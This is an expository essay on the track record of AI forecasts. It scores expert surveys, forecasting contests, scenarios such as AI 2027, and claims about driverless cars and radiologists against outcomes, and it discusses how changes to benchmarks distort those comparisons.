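The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. Suppose we start with a 20 percent chance that AI is near, which is odds of 1 to 4, and an expert then says that it is near. In this example, experts say so 90 percent of the time when it is true:

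| How often experts say "near" when AI is far | Likelihood ratio | New chance that AI is near |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% |

Past false alarms are a reason to move down the table. They can make a new forecast worthless as evidence, but they can't lower the chance that AI is near below the 20 percent we started with unless experts say "near" more often when AI is far than when it is near.

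We can estimate the false-alarm rate only if we also count the people who did not predict that human-level AI was near. In Michie's poll, 29 percent of respondents predicted it within twenty years, when it was further away than that. If 60 percent of such a group would make that prediction when human-level AI was within twenty years, the likelihood ratio would be about 2, and one member's prediction would raise the chance that it was that near from 20 percent to 34 percent. The 60 percent is a guess, because nobody has yet surveyed experts at a time that we know was less than twenty years before human-level AI. Public statements deserve less weight. All six from before 1980 gave dates less than thirty years away, so people who made public predictions at that time seem to have been optimistic regardless of the evidence.

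False alarms can also be evidence against the theory behind a forecast. Suppose someone thinks that AI has the same chance of arriving every year, with even odds of arriving within any twenty-year period. They can honestly say "twenty years" forever, as AI Impacts observes of such forecasts. But the theory implies only a 9 percent chance of seventy years without success, so that record is evidence against it, just as it is against high first-trial probabilities in Davidson's method.

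The record of pre-2016 predictions is little evidence against methods that gave later dates, such as the one behind Moravec's 1988 forecast of humanlike machines by about 2028. The test of a new forecast is whether its reasoning would have produced false alarms if people had used it earlier.

In 1995, Simon's failed chess forecast was a poor reason to dismiss Russell and Norvig's. They had thirty years of ratings, while Simon had generalized from a handful of programs. Their method would not have repeated his mistake of predicting success too early. At the rate chess programs improved between 1957 and 1984, the programs would have reached Kasparov's peak rating only in the early 2020s, more than fifteen years after they actually did.

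## How have forecasts made since 2016 turned out?

Russell and Norvig's chess forecast was easy to check because it concerned one measurable event two years away. Since 2016, researchers have collected many such forecasts about AI, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Seven milestones from 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) replied. Those who didn't reply had worked in the field somewhat longer and had more citations. Neither seniority nor citations predicted a respondent's dates for human-level AI, so these differences probably did little to bias the results.

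The survey asked when each of 32 milestones would become feasible. The team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found how many years the average took to reach 50 percent. The dates below count those years from mid-2016.

| Milestone | 50% date | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | mid-2019 | not done by January 2022 | at least 2½ years too early |
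| Win the World Series of Poker | start of 2020 | Pluribus beat top players, July 2019 | half a year too late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | start of 2022 | robots in 2024 demonstrations were still much slower | at least 2 years too early |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | late 2024 | no public demonstration by then | too early |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | early 2025 | Agent57, March 2020 | 5 years too late |
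| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | start of 2026 | chatbots, 2022–23 | about 3 years too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek's model, late 2025, by the company's account | about 24 years too late |

The outcomes for Angry Birds, poker and Atari come from Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), who ran a follow-up survey in 2019. The DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student scored 90. The other three outcomes are based on public demonstrations, without a formal test.

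The researchers were too optimistic about robots and about Angry Birds, in which players must judge how blocks will fall. They were too pessimistic about writing and mathematics. They gave AI a 50 percent chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top journals by about 2059. By 2023, a new sample of researchers put that date at 2045. Astra's ten mathematical advances in 2026 don't show that AI can do this routinely, but they suggest that it may do so before 2045.

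Some misses are hard to score because the forecasts were for when a milestone would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could reach it within a year if it tried. The survey's forecast for beating the best StarCraft players at least half the time was mid-2022. DeepMind turned to other work after AlphaStar reached the top 0.15 percent of European players in 2019, so we don't know whether another year of work would have been enough.

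The size of an error also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 data by taking the median of the parameters that define each person's probability curve, instead of averaging the probabilities. This moved the date for Atari from early 2025 to late 2033, which increased the forecast's error from 5 years to more than 13. The date for poker moved to mid-2021. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgment.

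By the second method, the 2016 respondents expected about four milestones to be reached by the start of 2022, with a range of one to seven. Zhang and colleagues counted two. The forecasts look reasonable as a group, although some individual dates were far too early and others far too late. Being closer to the event didn't help much with Atari. The 2019 respondents gave a date of 2024, even though they were surveyed only five or six months before DeepMind announced Agent57.

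### Why did one survey give both 2047 and 2116?

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, or machines that beat people at every task, by 2047. Other respondents forecast full automation of labor, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave it a 50 percent chance by 2116.

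The two dates should be close together because occupations consist of tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible reasons for the gap but doesn't claim to know which is right:

- Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume no major disruption to science.
- The people asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.
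- Some may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions to consider only feasibility.

The 2016 answers were also inconsistent. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task within 45 years, but not to be able to do an AI researcher's job for 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where the respondents had studied.

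Forecasts also depended heavily on whether the question asked for dates or probabilities. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34. The published date of 2047 weights the two groups equally, because nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts.

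AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the organizers sent 19,874 invitations, got 2,052 replies (10 percent) and analyzed 1,580 of them. The response rate in 2023 was 15 percent.

| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
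|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date for every task has moved earlier three times in a row. If forecasters made full use of the evidence, we couldn't predict the direction of their next revision. The run of three is only weak evidence that they revised too slowly, because the first change was just one year and different people answered each time. In the 2019 survey, 49 people who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date later, from 2062 to 2076, but a change that large could easily be chance in a group that small.

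The newest survey probably includes too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because its organizers found participants through conferences where those companies now publish less. Its responses were also more than 18 months old when it was published.

The forecasts' 50 percent dates are all still in the future. The 2016 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, but that is almost no evidence of how accurate they were.

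### Forecasting contests

In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI systems' scores on four tests. Two tested how well systems recognize videos and deliberately altered images. The other two were MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. He compared the forecasts with published results a year later, in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*. The forecasters had expected a best score of 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022, but Google's Minerva reached 50.3 percent. They hadn't expected a score of about 50 percent until 2025. On MMLU, they had expected 57.1 percent, and the best score was 67.5 percent.

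In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The institute scored the early questions in 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. Two companies' systems reached that level in July 2025. On four AI questions, including those on the Olympiad and the MATH benchmark, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for the experts.

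Those four results aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models helped with all of them. Still, both groups expected much slower progress, and the people chosen for their forecasting skill did worse than the experts.

A more recent group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the end of 2024. Epoch AI wrote the analysis with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

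| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
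| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model scored 24 percent on FrontierMath and 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which made results on those two benchmarks easier to forecast for people who answered later.

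The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey used an old figure for OpenAI. The three companies' true starting total was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought that total to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers of its models. The median forecasts of an increase were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many forecasters doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26 (own calculation), slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time.

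### Forecasts that are hard to score

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Few of the long-range questions have answers yet, but the institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

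One of the panel's best-known results was first reported in a misleading way. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that experts gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Its *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality in 2030. These claims differ because someone who is certain that exactly 23 of 100 panelists will choose that scenario would answer 23 percent, while thinking there is no chance that most panelists will. The institute changed the wording after a critic pointed out the difference.

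On Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, the predicted date for "weakly general AI" moved later even as AI improved. The median was no later than 2027 at the start of 2025 and August 2028 by late July 2026, so the expected wait was still about two years. To qualify, a single system must pass a strict Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and on a test of interpreting pronouns, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. The Turing test is modeled on a contest that last ran in 2019, so some of the delay may reflect doubts about when anyone will run the tests rather than about what AI can do.

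### Two scenarios by Kokotajlo

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly predicted widespread excitement about chatbots and training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. He expected AI to match expert players at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022, so that date was probably too late. He also expected propaganda and censorship by AI to split the internet into separate political territories by the mid-2020s, which has not happened to anything like that extent. Most people who have graded the story read the forum where he posted it, and they had to decide for themselves what counted as a prediction.

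*AI 2027*, which he and four others published in April 2025, is easier to score because it includes numbers. In early 2026 the authors graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, two years of progress in the scenario would take about three years.

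AI 2027 overestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise. It predicted 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 65 percent on OSWorld by mid-2025. By Epoch AI's figures, the best system passed the OSWorld target by the end of the year but was still at 80.9 percent on SWE-bench. These misses of a few months are much smaller than the error on MATH in Steinhardt's contest, where forecasters underestimated progress. The scenario's most important predictions, about AI taking over AI research in 2027, can't be graded yet.

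The authors have since moved their dates both earlier and later. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the expected dates slightly earlier. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecasters previously estimated this date from METR's time horizons, but now say this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon such a system would need, or whether any would be enough.

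They now prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and this gain is assumed to double at regular intervals. After three doublings the gain would be 4, and programmers would work five times as fast. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a further update from the AI Futures Project in November, with a title that puts the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". These revisions are new forecasts, so they don't show that the original scenario was right.

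### Driverless cars and radiologists

Some of the best-known forecasts since 2016 were far too early. In August 2016, Ford promised a fleet of cars without steering wheels or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021. Ford never launched the fleet, and Argo AI, which it had backed to develop the technology, closed in 2022. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. Tesla began a small paid robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

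These forecasts were right that cars could drive themselves. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless ride service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. But a company can choose an area its cars handle well, whereas replacing drivers everywhere requires handling rare situations that may not have appeared in years of testing. Expanding to each new city also takes time and money.

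Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar mistake about medicine. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In May 2025, *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 percent since 2016, to more than 400. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

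Hinton had some reason for confidence, since programs had just matched eye specialists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease. But a radiologist looks for hundreds of conditions, advises other doctors and performs some procedures. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans, so demand for radiologists may rise even as AI does part of their work.

### Do errors depend on what people forecast?

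In these cases, forecasts of test scores were usually too low and forecasts of machines replacing people were too high. A plausible reason is that a benchmark is a fixed set of clear tasks, so developers can work directly on raising the score. A job includes tasks that nobody has written down, and an employer may need a system to be right almost every time before it can replace a worker.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because different people made the two kinds of forecast. The low forecasts of test scores came from cautious researchers and superforecasters, while several of the high forecasts came from people who sold cars or were enthusiastic about their own field. The AI Digest survey partly avoids this problem because the same people forecast both benchmarks and effects on the world. Their benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but they expected about half the revenue the companies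 earned and more than three times as much public concern as there was.

The revenue result makes it hard to correct forecasts with a simple rule, such as accepting those about ability and delaying those about adoption. Customers paid for AI much sooner than enthusiasts expected, even though hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Buying an assistant for existing staff is much easier than reorganizing a hospital to work without them. "Adoption" covers both, so forecasters need to specify which they mean.

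We have less evidence about long tasks that AI carries out on its own. *AI 2027* somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks of these tasks, while AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on software repairs and underestimated it on computer use. These tests give a system a clear goal and a way to check the result. As Epoch AI notes, real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, so even with an accurate forecast of RE-Bench scores, we wouldn't know when AI will be able to do that research.

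### When the test changes

Scoring a long-range forecast requires measurements that are comparable from year to year. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked whether the public record provides them by auditing 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to August 12, 2026. Only seven of the systems have both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon, which leaves very little data for predicting one from the other.

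Costa also compared seven systems' results on the old and new versions of METR's test. On a logarithmic scale, time horizons rose 1.206 times as fast on the new test as on the old one, so a doubling on the old test corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one (2<sup>1.206</sup>). If the horizon doubled every seven months on the old test, it would double every 5.8 months on the new one (own calculation). A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting for this could mistake a change in the test for faster progress.

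The size of the effect is uncertain because there are only seven systems. Costa's 95 percent interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, which corresponds to doubling times between 6.9 and 5.0 months. The calculation also treats the old measurements as exact, and it doesn't show which version is more accurate. But over several years of compounding, a modest difference in slope can make a large difference in the final date.

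Of the 71 measurements that Costa counted as substantive, 52 (73 percent) came from METR's time-horizon program. If METR's tasks favor AI systems, most of this evidence will be wrong in the same direction. The audit is a preprint. Its sample isn't a complete list of AI systems, so the percentage applies only to Costa's collection.

Faulty tests can also make a benchmark misleading, even if it never changes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so a model that hadn't seen the problems before could hardly score above 84 percent. Epoch AI found that the models it had tested had together solved 87 percent, so 84 percent is only an approximate ceiling. Still,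 the AI Digest forecasters' 88 percent may have been too high partly because of the faulty tests.

### Do good short-range forecasts support long-range ones?

A forecaster who predicted last year's benchmarks well has shown some understanding of how AI is progressing. That would make their date for human-level AI more believable if people with different dates also made different short-range predictions, but so far people's dates and their short-range predictions are only weakly linked.

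In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the dates respondents gave for the milestones and the date they gave for human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the short-range questions in its 2022 tournament was unrelated to how worried they were about long-term risks.

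People can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, an author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They disagree partly about how much benchmark progress counts as progress toward human-level AI. If both had given an 80 percent chance that the best FrontierMath score would reach 40 percent in 2025, the result would not have favored either view. If Erdil had given a 20 percent chance instead, a score of at least 40 percent would have favored Lifland's view by four to one.

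The most useful short-range forecasts are therefore about questions on which the two sides disagree, such as how much AI speeds up experienced programmers or whether companies let it run research projects unsupervised. Even a long record of success on those questions would mostly cover forecasts made a year or two ahead. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were off by only half a year on poker, which was less than four years away, but by about 24 years on the Putnam, which they thought was more than thirty years away.
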